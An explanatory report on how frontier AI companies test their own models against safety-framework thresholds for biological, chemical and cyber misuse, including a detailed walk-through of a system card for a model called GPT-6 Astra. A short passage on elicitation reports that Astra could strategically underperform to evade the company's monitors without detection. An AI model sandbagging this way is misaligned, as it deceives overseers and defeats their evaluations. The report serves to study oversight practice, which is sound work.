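# How frontier AI companies monitor their own models for catastrophic misuse capabilities

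## What is self-monitoring for catastrophic misuse, and why do AI companies do it themselves?

Self-monitoring for catastrophic misuse means that AI companies test their own models for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, judge the results themselves, and decide what protection a model needs before they train it further or release it. These abilities mostly concern biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other developers publish their rules for this work in policies generally called safety frameworks. They report many of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models.

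The frameworks apply to frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. There is no agreed technical cut-off. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains pledges by 16 companies, which cover models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also defines frontier models by capability, with no threshold for size or the computing power used in training. A model therefore stops counting as a frontier model as better ones appear.

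Catastrophic misuse occurs when people deliberately use a model to cause mass casualties or comparable damage. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) put the scale at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and counted only harm that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives almost the same figures. Fraud and phishing are far more common, but a typical case falls well below that threshold, and companies handle them under other policies. Anthropic also treated the possibility of a model acting on its own against its developers' intentions as a separate danger.

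### Capability, uplift and risk

A capability is something a model can do, such as answer a hard virology question or find a flaw in software. Uplift is how much the model improves a particular person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with using the other tools that person has. A very capable model may give little uplift if a search engine returns the same answer, or if the user is an expert who already knows it. Risk also depends on factors such as how many people want to do harm, whether they can get access to the model, and whether its safeguards stop them.

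How much danger a model appears to add depends on what it is compared with. Anthropic's first policy compared models with search engines and textbooks, and expressly excluded other companies' language models. Anthropic wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom" in which each developer could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. However, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that some companies describe the risk they will tolerate as the risk a new model adds to that from existing models and other technologies. Under that approach, the bar for concern can rise every time a competitor releases a model.

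OpenAI (2023) distinguished capability from risk in the first version of its framework. It planned to run the same tests on two versions of each model, one without safety measures and one with them. The company would use the first score to determine how much security and protection the model needed, and the second to check whether the protection worked.

### The conditional promise

The core of a safety framework is a conditional promise that if a model can do X, the company will do Y before further training or release. Researchers call this an if-then commitment, and they call the level of ability that triggers it a capability threshold.

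The promise usually has two parts because a dangerous model can lead to harm in two ways. A customer may get it to help, which the company can try to prevent with refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access. Or a thief may copy its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves, and may then be able to remove the developer's safeguards. So a model may need strong security as soon as it exists, even if the company never sells it.

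Suppose a company worries that its next model could help people with a year of college biology make a known biological weapon. It writes a rule that applies if the model gives these people a large advantage over what they could do with the internet alone. Under that rule, the company will not release the model until filters and monitoring reliably block that kind of help, and will not train a stronger model until the weights are safe from theft by criminal groups.

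To find out, the company recruits 80 students and sets them a harmless planning task of similar difficulty. Forty of them use only the internet, and 6 (15%) succeed. The other forty also use a version of the model without refusal training (a "helpful-only" model), and 18 (45%) succeed. The company had decided beforehand to treat a doubling of the success rate as a warning sign, so it delays the release. Engineers add the filters, specialists spend several weeks trying to get around them, and the company repeats the trial with the protected version. This time 7 of 40 succeed, about as many as with the internet alone, and the company releases the model. The filters greatly reduce how much of the model's ability an ordinary user can access, but they don't change the underlying ability. They also don't stop someone who steals the model, which is why the rule on security is separate.

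Almost every step in that story depends on the company's own judgement. The company had to decide that the harmless task resembled the real one, that a doubling was the right alarm level, and that the specialists had tried hard enough.

### Where the frameworks came from

In July 2023 several AI companies gave the White House voluntary commitments on safety and security. The conditional form of such commitments, in which the protections required depend on what a model can do, came from METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR asked developers to specify the capabilities they could not yet handle safely, the protections they would need, the tests that would give early warning, what they would do if a model went past the limit, and how others could check that they had kept their commitments.

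METR hoped the idea would appeal to people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was. Those who feared a catastrophe would get a commitment to stop when tests found dangerous capabilities, and those who thought it was too early to worry would see development continue until then. METR acknowledged that this would work only if the tests were accurate. It warned that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch real danger without constant false alarms.

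If cautious companies stopped and careless ones did not, the policies might make matters worse. METR suggested that in that case, a developer that had exhausted its other options, including lobbying hard for regulation, could continue if it openly told its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. METR expected voluntary promises to be insufficient regardless. A month after publication, following complaints from readers, it revised the page to clarify that it did not intend such policies to replace regulation.

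Anthropic adopted the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its proposal. The two had worked on it together, and Anthropic credited METR with originating the approach. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed its then-current model, Claude 2, at level 2, where a model shows early signs of dangerous capabilities but isn't reliable enough to provide meaningful help. Level 3 would begin when access to a model substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It admitted to an element of "building the airplane while flying it", and left level 4 undefined until it reached level 3.

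OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with the test version of its Preparedness Framework, which graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four risk areas. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below with safety measures in place, and would develop it further only if it scored high or below. A dedicated team would run the tests and a Safety Advisory Group would review the evidence. OpenAI's leadership, by default the chief executive, would make the decision, and the board could overrule it. OpenAI also said that qualified, independent third parties would audit the evaluations.

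Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, described how a model could contribute to severe harm for each kind of danger. It called the minimum ability a model would need to do so a Critical Capability Level. Because testing happens at intervals, the company planned "early warning evaluations" that a model would pass some way before reaching that level. If a model passed them before the right protections were ready, the company would pause further development or release, or take other steps, such as more precise tests, to make sure the model did not reach the level unprotected.

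In 2024 this was planning for the future. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described the risks as beyond the reach of models at the time. By 2025, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons.

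Companies have also revised their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular outside grading of AI companies, records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. The 16 original signatories included the three companies above and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. They promised to assess their models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate protection,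 and to explain how they chose them. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 12 of them had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing similar, including Mistral and Zhipu, and two others, IBM and Samsung, whose documents METR did not count. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) to publish a full framework. It also found none at DeepSeek or Alibaba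 Cloud, which had not signed at Seoul.

Some published frameworks also omit parts of the Seoul commitments. These cover halting both development and release, but METR found conditions for halting development in only 8 of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting a release in 9.

### Why the work fell to the companies

AI companies test their own models for dangerous capabilities largely because only they have access to the models before release, when the tests are meant to find such capabilities. OpenAI's first framework called for tests before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled. It also called for tests on versions specially trained for a particular kind of misuse, with no safety measures at all. Nobody outside OpenAI could have run these tests without extensive access inside the company.

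Testing is also expensive. Weak testing can miss what a determined attacker would find, so testers work to draw out the most a model can do, a process called elicitation. Anthropic's first policy placed a model at level 3 if it could reach the dangerous capability with extra training and tools costing less than 1% of the original training bill. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that means allowing for up to $1 million of additional work. In 2023, the people who could do this work and the computers they needed were mostly at the companies.

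No regulator required this monitoring. METR described its proposal as a first step that concerned developers could take quickly on their own, while everyone learned which tests and rules might later work as law. Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top" in which developers would solve safety problems so that they could keep building, and compared its policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before selling a product. But Bengio and colleagues point out that safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically have no explicit numerical limits on risk, and that no standardised outside audits of them exist. When they wrote in February 2026, most of the practice was still voluntary, though the EU and California had begun to make parts of it legally required.

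Outside specialists such as METR also test models, usually by agreement with the developer. Governments have set up institutes to do the same, starting with Britain's, now called the AI Security Institute, and leaders at the Seoul summit agreed to link these institutes in an international network. But an institute that relies on voluntary access may have to wait for it. Four major developers agreed in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release, but three of them had yet to give the British institute that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Limited expertise is also a constraint. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical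 evaluation and in verifying what companies do.

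## Which capabilities do companies promise to watch, and where do they draw the line?

Each company chose which dangers to watch and set its own thresholds, but the choices overlap a good deal. When METR compared the 12 published frameworks in December 2025, it found three dangers that most of them cover: models that help people make biological weapons, models that automate or strengthen cyberattacks, and models that do AI research at the level of human experts. Companies watch for automated research, though it is not itself a form of misuse, because faster research could bring on the other dangers before anyone is ready for them.

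In their frameworks, all 12 companies describe protective measures for released models, some form of accountability, and a process for updating the policy. All except Naver describe how they will secure model weights. Fewer companies include the details an outsider would need to check their promises. Nine set capability thresholds (Naver, Cohere and Nvidia do not), nine state when or how often they will test, and only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing.

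Two of the main frameworks have changed since METR's comparison. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would develop the framework further, but two weeks later it classified and released GPT-6 Astra under the existing thresholds.

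The table shows which dangers seven of the companies track. The entries for Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon follow METR's comparison.

| Company | Biological and chemical weapons | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Cyberattacks | Mass manipulation | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Under study, no threshold | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
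| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, exploratory | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

No Chinese developer appears in the table, because none of the 12 frameworks comes from a Chinese company.

### Why the lists differ

OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability only if five conditions are met. The capability must have a plausible path to causing harm, tests must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be catastrophic in scale. The harm must also be new, meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with tools such as those available in 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or impossible to repair.

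OpenAI's original list included persuasion, but the company has since dropped it. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. Google DeepMind still has a threshold for a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, though it calls the research nascent and the threshold exploratory.

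OpenAI defends the change partly on practical grounds, arguing that monitoring after release is a better way to catch influence operations than testing a model beforehand. It makes this argument in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and EU law and which does list harmful manipulation as a risk. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejected the company's reasons for dropping the category. He accepted that society has to respond to some kinds of persuasion, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. Monitoring would also miss a campaign run on stolen weights, because OpenAI can only monitor a model that it runs itself.

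Companies differ in how they treat nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI notes that building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment, and that much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so a company cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting. It therefore puts nuclear and radiological weapons in a "research category", which it studies without setting a threshold. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon instead group them with chemical and biological weapons as CBRN. Anthropic used to do the same, but its current thresholds name only chemical and biological weapons.

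Anthropic has also changed how its policy treats cyberattacks. The version that METR compared covered "cyber operations", but the current one has no threshold specifically for hacking. Its four thresholds are for known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic says the policy is only one part of its approach to safety and that its usage policy deals with other concerns.

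### Biological and chemical weapons

A weapons threshold must specify whom the model helps, how much it helps them, what that help is compared with, and how bad the result could be. The three most detailed frameworks specify these as follows.

| Threshold | Who gets help | How much help | Compared with | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | People with a basic technical background | "Meaningful" help that enables them to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 | No figure in the threshold itself |
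| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Enables a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without a person | Not stated | Potentially millions of deaths |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Significantly" helps them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Not stated | Serious potential for catastrophic damage |
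| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Replaces one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Google DeepMind, Tracked | People with low to medium resources | Enough to create a material risk of an attack | No generative AI | Significant but not severe |
| Google DeepMind, Critical | People with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm in set scenarios | No generative AI | Severe |

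OpenAI classifies a capability as High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and as Critical if it creates a danger with no ready precedent. In biology, a High model lets more people do what trained specialists can already do, which makes attacks with known agents more likely and more frequent. A Critical model makes a new weapon possible or carries out the process of making one without people. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development, even if it plans no release.

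OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the word "critical" for different levels of capability. OpenAI's High level concerns novices with known weapons, and its Critical level concerns experts and new weapons. Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Level for weapons concerns people with limited means, so it is closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a Tracked Capability Level beneath it, for the same kind of people but a smaller amount of harm. Google DeepMind has no level for a well-resourced team that uses a model to invent a new weapon.

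Anthropic describes in unusual detail the kind of team its threshold covers. The team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, which the company considers realistic for an actual attacker. A model crosses the threshold if it can stand in for a specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this threshold among those the company updated that year. In the version that METR compared, the top threshold for weapons concerned state programmes with moderate resources.

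Any baseline the three companies state is fixed, so a competitor's new release does not raise the threshold for concern. However, Google DeepMind allows itself to consider what other public models can do when it later judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The other companies categorize the same capabilities in their own ways. Microsoft has four levels. As METR quotes them, a model is rated medium if it gives some help to an expert working on a known weapon. It is rated high if it gives meaningful help to an expert working on a novel weapon, or to someone with a scientific education working on a known one. It is rated critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person, or helps an expert develop something new and highly dangerous.

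Meta starts from three outcomes: small groups of low or moderate skill make a known weapon of medium impact, skilled and well-resourced groups make a known weapon of high impact, or groups with extensive resources develop a new one. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" one of these outcomes. The high and moderate thresholds depend on how much uplift the model gives. Amazon is concerned with models that could guide malicious actors in developing such weapons, and applies safeguards once tests show that a model has crossed its Critical Capability Threshold. xAI relies much more on numerical test scores.

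### Cyberattacks

OpenAI bases its cyber thresholds on the human labour a model replaces, regardless of the user's skill. A model is rated High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out. It could do this by running whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets (those with decent defences), or by automatically finding and exploiting useful software flaws. OpenAI is concerned that cheap, automated attacks could upset the present balance between attackers and defenders.

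A model reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, called this bar extremely high. It also found the High threshold vague and objected to that threshold's emphasis on automation, since a model might greatly strengthen human hackers well before it could replace them.

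On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had rated earlier models no higher than High. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the very high threshold it had set less than 17 months earlier.

The evidence OpenAI published fits the wording only loosely. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model broke out of a hardened browser, took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account, and used two previously unknown flaws during a benchmark test. Those are serious results, but a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. OpenAI judged the evidence as a whole rather than going through the severity levels one by one. It used its discretion cautiously, but the same loose wording would have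 let a less cautious company wait for more examples.

Under Google DeepMind's shorter definition, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it gives enough uplift with "high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at a severe scale. The definition is broad because it does not name an attacker, a type of target or a degree of automation, but this also means testers have little idea of what to look for. A model that helped amateurs with thousands of small attacks and a model that helped experts with one very large attack could both qualify if the total harm was great enough. Google DeepMind has no Tracked level for cyberattacks.

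### How the frameworks classify the same model

A hypothetical model reliably helps biology graduates make a known biological weapon that they could not have made with 2021 tools. It gives people with doctorates in the field no new information, and it cannot run a laboratory by itself.

This model is High under OpenAI's framework, and clearly not Critical. In the company's legal framework, it falls in the middle of three tiers, which is defined the same way as High. Under Anthropic's policy, it crosses the threshold for known weapons if the weapon could do catastrophic damage, but not the threshold for novel weapons. It is high on Microsoft's scale because the people it helps have a scientific education, and would be critical if it could help people without one to the same degree.

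Google DeepMind would place the model at the Critical Capability Level if the graduates could cause severe harm with its help, and at the Tracked level if the harm would be only significant. But the framework does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a staff member of the research organisation GovAI, makes this criticism but welcomes the Tracked level as a way to act before risks become severe. Meta's decision depends on whether the model "uniquely" enables the graduates, so the company would have to judge whether they could have done the same with another tool.

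Suppose the weapon would probably kill 200 people. OpenAI's High threshold still seems to apply as written, because it mentions only "known biological or chemical threats", although the framework as a whole is about harm to thousands. The legal framework sets a much lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Anthropic's policy probably would not cover the case, because it uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems.

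A model that saves experts months of work on a known weapon but is useless to graduates would attract less attention than one that helps only graduates. OpenAI's legal framework places minor help to experts in the lowest tier, and Microsoft rates it medium. The model would not cross either of Anthropic's weapons thresholds unless it could replace a world-leading specialist. The reasoning is that few people are already experts, so helping them adds fewer potential attackers than helping everyone with a science degree. That is sensible if attackers are mostly amateurs, but less reassuring if the main danger is a small, competent group short of time.

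### Words or numbers

These definitions depend heavily on words such as "meaningful", "significantly", "severe" and "reasonably hardened". Two careful companies could classify the same model differently based on the same results, and a company could decide what a word means after seeing the results. Google DeepMind admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and OpenAI describes its decisions as a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence.

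Critics want thresholds that an outsider could apply. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires companies that sign it to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds, saying they "offer important flexibility" while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

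METR singles out xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. A score is easy to check and hard to reinterpret afterwards, but the test may be a poor measure of the danger. A benchmark can also stop being informative. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for exploiting known software flaws, and OpenAI, worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, built a new test from more recent flaws.

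Many critics would prefer a limit on risk itself, as in aviation. Suppose that 20 people a year seriously try to make a certain weapon, and that 1 in 100 of them would succeed without AI. If a model without safeguards raised this to 3 in 100, it would add 0.4 successful attempts a year. A company could promise to keep the added number to no more than 0.01, which would require safeguards that stop at least 39 of every 40 people from getting useful help. The public could then argue about whether 0.01 was low enough. But nobody knows whether 2 people try each year or 200, and the estimated risk is a hundred times higher if it is 200.

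Companies can't observe would-be attackers in the way they can observe their own research, which makes it hard to set numerical thresholds for misuse. Their documents suggest that this obstacle is real, since they do use numbers where they can observe what they are counting. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met, among other ways, if AI probably accounts for a doubling in the pace of progress, which Anthropic defines as two years' worth of improvement in one year. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes a model that brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024.

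But companies could make some of their definitions more precise even without reliable risk estimates. Google DeepMind could say roughly how many deaths separate significant from severe harm without knowing how likely an attack is, and OpenAI gives such a figure in its legal framework. Otherwise, legal pressure for measurable tiers has not changed the definitions much. OpenAI calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but they are still descriptions in words, and the upper two largely repeat its existing High and Critical levels. It compares models' test results with scores fixed in advance and investigates further when a result is high.

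Anthropic now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe instead of a fixed list of tests and protections. It concedes that one developer's idea of a good argument may be very different from another's, so it would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are good enough. It expects this would probably work best through governance of all the leading developers, possibly as national regulation. In the meantime, it would have auditors and standards organisations review the arguments.

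## How does a company test whether a model has crossed the line?

A company tests indirectly whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, because it cannot have people try. It works out which parts of building one would stop most attackers, tests the model on harmless tasks that need the same abilities, and compares the scores with those of human experts. Staff then judge whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. The system card that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is detailed enough for readers to follow these steps for both biology and cyberattacks.

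### From a threat to a test

A company starts with threat modelling, in which it describes who might attack, how, and where a model could help them. When Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro, it looked for scenarios in which the model could plausibly add expected harm at a severe scale. It drew on published research, case studies, expert surveys and the judgement of its own staff. It called its harm estimates highly uncertain because there is so little historical data, and used them mainly to decide which scenarios to prioritise.

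The company then looks for bottlenecks, the steps at which most would-be attackers would fail. OpenAI believes practical laboratory skill is one of the main bottlenecks for novices who want to make a known biological weapon. This skill includes troubleshooting failed experiments and tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and seldom write down. For experts who want to make something new, the bottlenecks OpenAI lists include creative ideas and pathogen design. OpenAI concentrates on biology because a biological attack could be more severe than a chemical one, and it uses the biology results to classify a model for both kinds of weapon.

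Even a well-made test will mislead if the experts pick the wrong bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of current practice by an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of a model that fails a test of inventing new biological threats but might still help an attacker in another way that nobody tested.

How much testing a model needs depends on how capable it is. The least demanding method is to compare its scores on biology benchmarks with those of an older model the company has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, testing can stop. A stronger model needs tests of whether it can overcome particular bottlenecks in an attack. If it can, the company can simulate a large part of an attack by asking novices to carry out the main steps with and without the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies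 don't always follow this order, and some add safeguards after a model passes the bottleneck tests, without waiting for a simulation.

### Questions, tasks, experts and trials

Question sets are the quickest tests to run, so a company can repeat them on many versions of a model. OpenAI and Anthropic both use one called the Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. In the version OpenAI runs, each of the 322 questions describes a problem in a virology laboratory, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. A random guess has about one chance in 16 of being right when there are four statements and one in 1,000 when there are ten.

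Open-ended questions are harder than multiple-choice ones because the model cannot work backwards from the options. OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory procedures from a public set called ProtocolQA and removed the answer choices. Those procedures are well known, so a model may have read about them in training. For another test, TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write down 52 procedures they had used themselves and could not have found online in that form. The scientists then introduced errors, described the failed result, and wrote three questions about each procedure.

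In an agentic task, the model has tools and time and must produce a result. Dyno Therapeutics developed one such task about the protein shell of a virus that researchers use to deliver gene therapies. The model receives 5,000 variants of the shell, with measurements of how well each one assembles, and must predict how well another 1,100 assemble. It can write and run programs and search the web.

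Expert-led probing, or red teaming, is less standardised. Specialists spend hours or days working with the model on a dangerous scenario, then rate how much it helped and whether the resulting plan would work. They can follow up a strange answer or notice a mistake that an automatic grader would miss. But experts can reach very different conclusions about the same model.

Finally, a randomised uplift study measures uplift directly by comparing people who work with a model to people who work without one. Of the four methods, it comes closest to measuring what the capability thresholds describe, but it is slow and expensive. Anthropic may omit uplift trials for a model that is no more capable than existing ones, because the result would be unlikely to change its assessment.

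### What uplift studies have found

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measures how much language models help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. One group could use language models, and the other had only ordinary internet access. Both groups answered questions from several benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and did some coding tasks.

The models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The reported improvement was 4.16 times (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which appears to compare odds, since 17% is only about three and a half times 5%. On one coding task, the average score was 0.778 with a model and 0.167 without. On many of the benchmarks, novices with a model came close to human experts or beat them. The exception was a long-form virology test, where the group without models scored slightly higher (0.582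 against 0.534), a difference too small to mean much.

Results in a physical laboratory were much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes what its researchers call the largest and longest randomised trial of this kind. Novices attempted a series of tasks modelled on a genetic engineering workflow. Access to models did not make them more likely to complete the core sequence of tasks, which was the outcome the researchers had chosen in advance. However, participants with a model needed less time and fewer attempts to grow cells.

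The trial is only weak evidence that models do not help in the laboratory. Few people in either group completed the sequence, so it could easily have missed a real effect, and its participants used models from mid-2025. But it shows why a model that scores well on a question set may not be of practical help. Experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

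OpenAI draws on earlier laboratory studies when it assesses biological capability, and it accepts that further studies could change its classification of Astra. For now, it relies heavily on question sets.

### Setting the alarm level

A company first has to decide what score would trigger action. Companies often use the performance of human experts as the benchmark. The Frontier Model Forum reasons that if a novice with a model still does much worse than an expert on the key technical tasks, those tasks probably still hold the novice back. This assumes that the danger becomes unacceptable only when novices with the model get close to expert level.

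OpenAI usually sets its indicative threshold at the 80th percentile of experts, the score that about four in five of them fail to beat. For the virology test, SecureBio recruited 36 virologists, who scored 22.1% on average. OpenAI estimated the 80th percentile by rounding the 78th, which was 30.8%, to 31%. It used 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience to set a threshold of 54% for ProtocolQA, and 12 to set one of 36.4% for TroubleshootingBench. With only 12 people, the 80th percentile depends mostly on how the best two or three scored.

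The fourth test has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, which OpenAI built with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Here OpenAI compares the model with experts as a group, counting their most common answer to each question as the group's answer. The group scores 80%. A group usually does better than most of its members because individual mistakes cancel out, so this is probably a harder standard than the 80th percentile would be.

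### Getting the model's best performance

OpenAI tries different prompts and supporting software to elicit a model's capabilities, but it treats the results as a lower bound on what the model could do. Attackers also have time to improve their methods, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends allowing for better techniques that people may discover after release, or treating an assessment as valid only for a limited period.

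How much effort testers need to make depends on the attacker the company has in mind. A skilled group might retrain a stolen model to remove its refusals, while an amateur would probably rely on common jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. The Forum suggests that testers work closely with the staff who run the last stages of training, because those staff know best how to get good results from the model.

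Refusals are the most common obstacle in testing. The usual solution is a helpful-only model, but Anthropic found that even its helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused dangerous biology tasks or did worse on them than it should have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes it as standard to run cyber evaluations on models without the cyber safeguards they have at release.

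A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could strategically underperform without being detected. Astra can therefore hide its abilities under pressure, though this doesn't show that it did so in the biology or cyber tests.

### How Astra reached High in biology

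OpenAI ran the four question sets on a version of Astra with refusal training, and it reports two scores for each. The raw score counts refusals as wrong answers, while the refusal-adjusted score counts them as right, on the cautious assumption that the model could have answered correctly. The two scores are therefore lower and upper estimates of how Astra would have done if it had attempted every question.

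| Test | Indicative threshold | Raw score | Refusal-adjusted score | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% | Yes, on both scores |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% | No, on either score |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% | Only after adjustment |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% | Yes, on both scores |

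The adjustment changes only the result of the tacit knowledge test. Astra's raw score on that test is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60. Another 16 responses were refusals or "safe completions", in which the model responds but leaves out the dangerous part, and 6 were wrong. Counting the 16 as correct gives 54 out of 60, or 90%.

Astra would have needed to get at least 10 of the 16 questions it refused right to reach 80%. That seems likely, since it got 38 of the other 44 right, though the refused questions may have been harder. SecureBio corrects for refusals differently, by leaving those questions out. Astra would then score 86%, still above the threshold.

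Because refusals count as successes, a model that refused all 60 questions would get an adjusted score of 100%. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, so OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some of Astra's reported scores mostly to safety training and not to a real change in ability. The adjusted score helps ensure that refusals don't hide a danger, but it is a poor way to track progress from one model to the next.

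Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests after adjustment, and OpenAI decided to treat it as High, which it described as a precaution. OpenAI had also treated its earlier ChatGPT agent as High, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The three results are weaker evidence than they seem, because OpenAI believes that TroubleshootingBench and the tacit knowledge test may be saturated, meaning that models now score so well that the tests no longer distinguish between them. It is considering retiring both. Of the two tests that would remain, Astra scores far above the threshold on one and below it on the other, ProtocolQA. It is surprising that Astra falls short of the experts on ProtocolQA, which covers well-known published procedures. A company that required a model to clear every bottleneck test could have used that result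 to argue for a lower classification.

### Why Astra did not reach Critical

For the Critical level, which concerns new threats and fully automated work, OpenAI mainly tests whether the model can design biological parts, by asking it to predict laboratory measurements. Three of the four current tests are new and use unpublished data, so Astra could not have learned the answers in training. Astra's refusal training covers many of the relevant topics, so OpenAI also ran the three new tests on a helpful-only version. The table gives the better of the two results.

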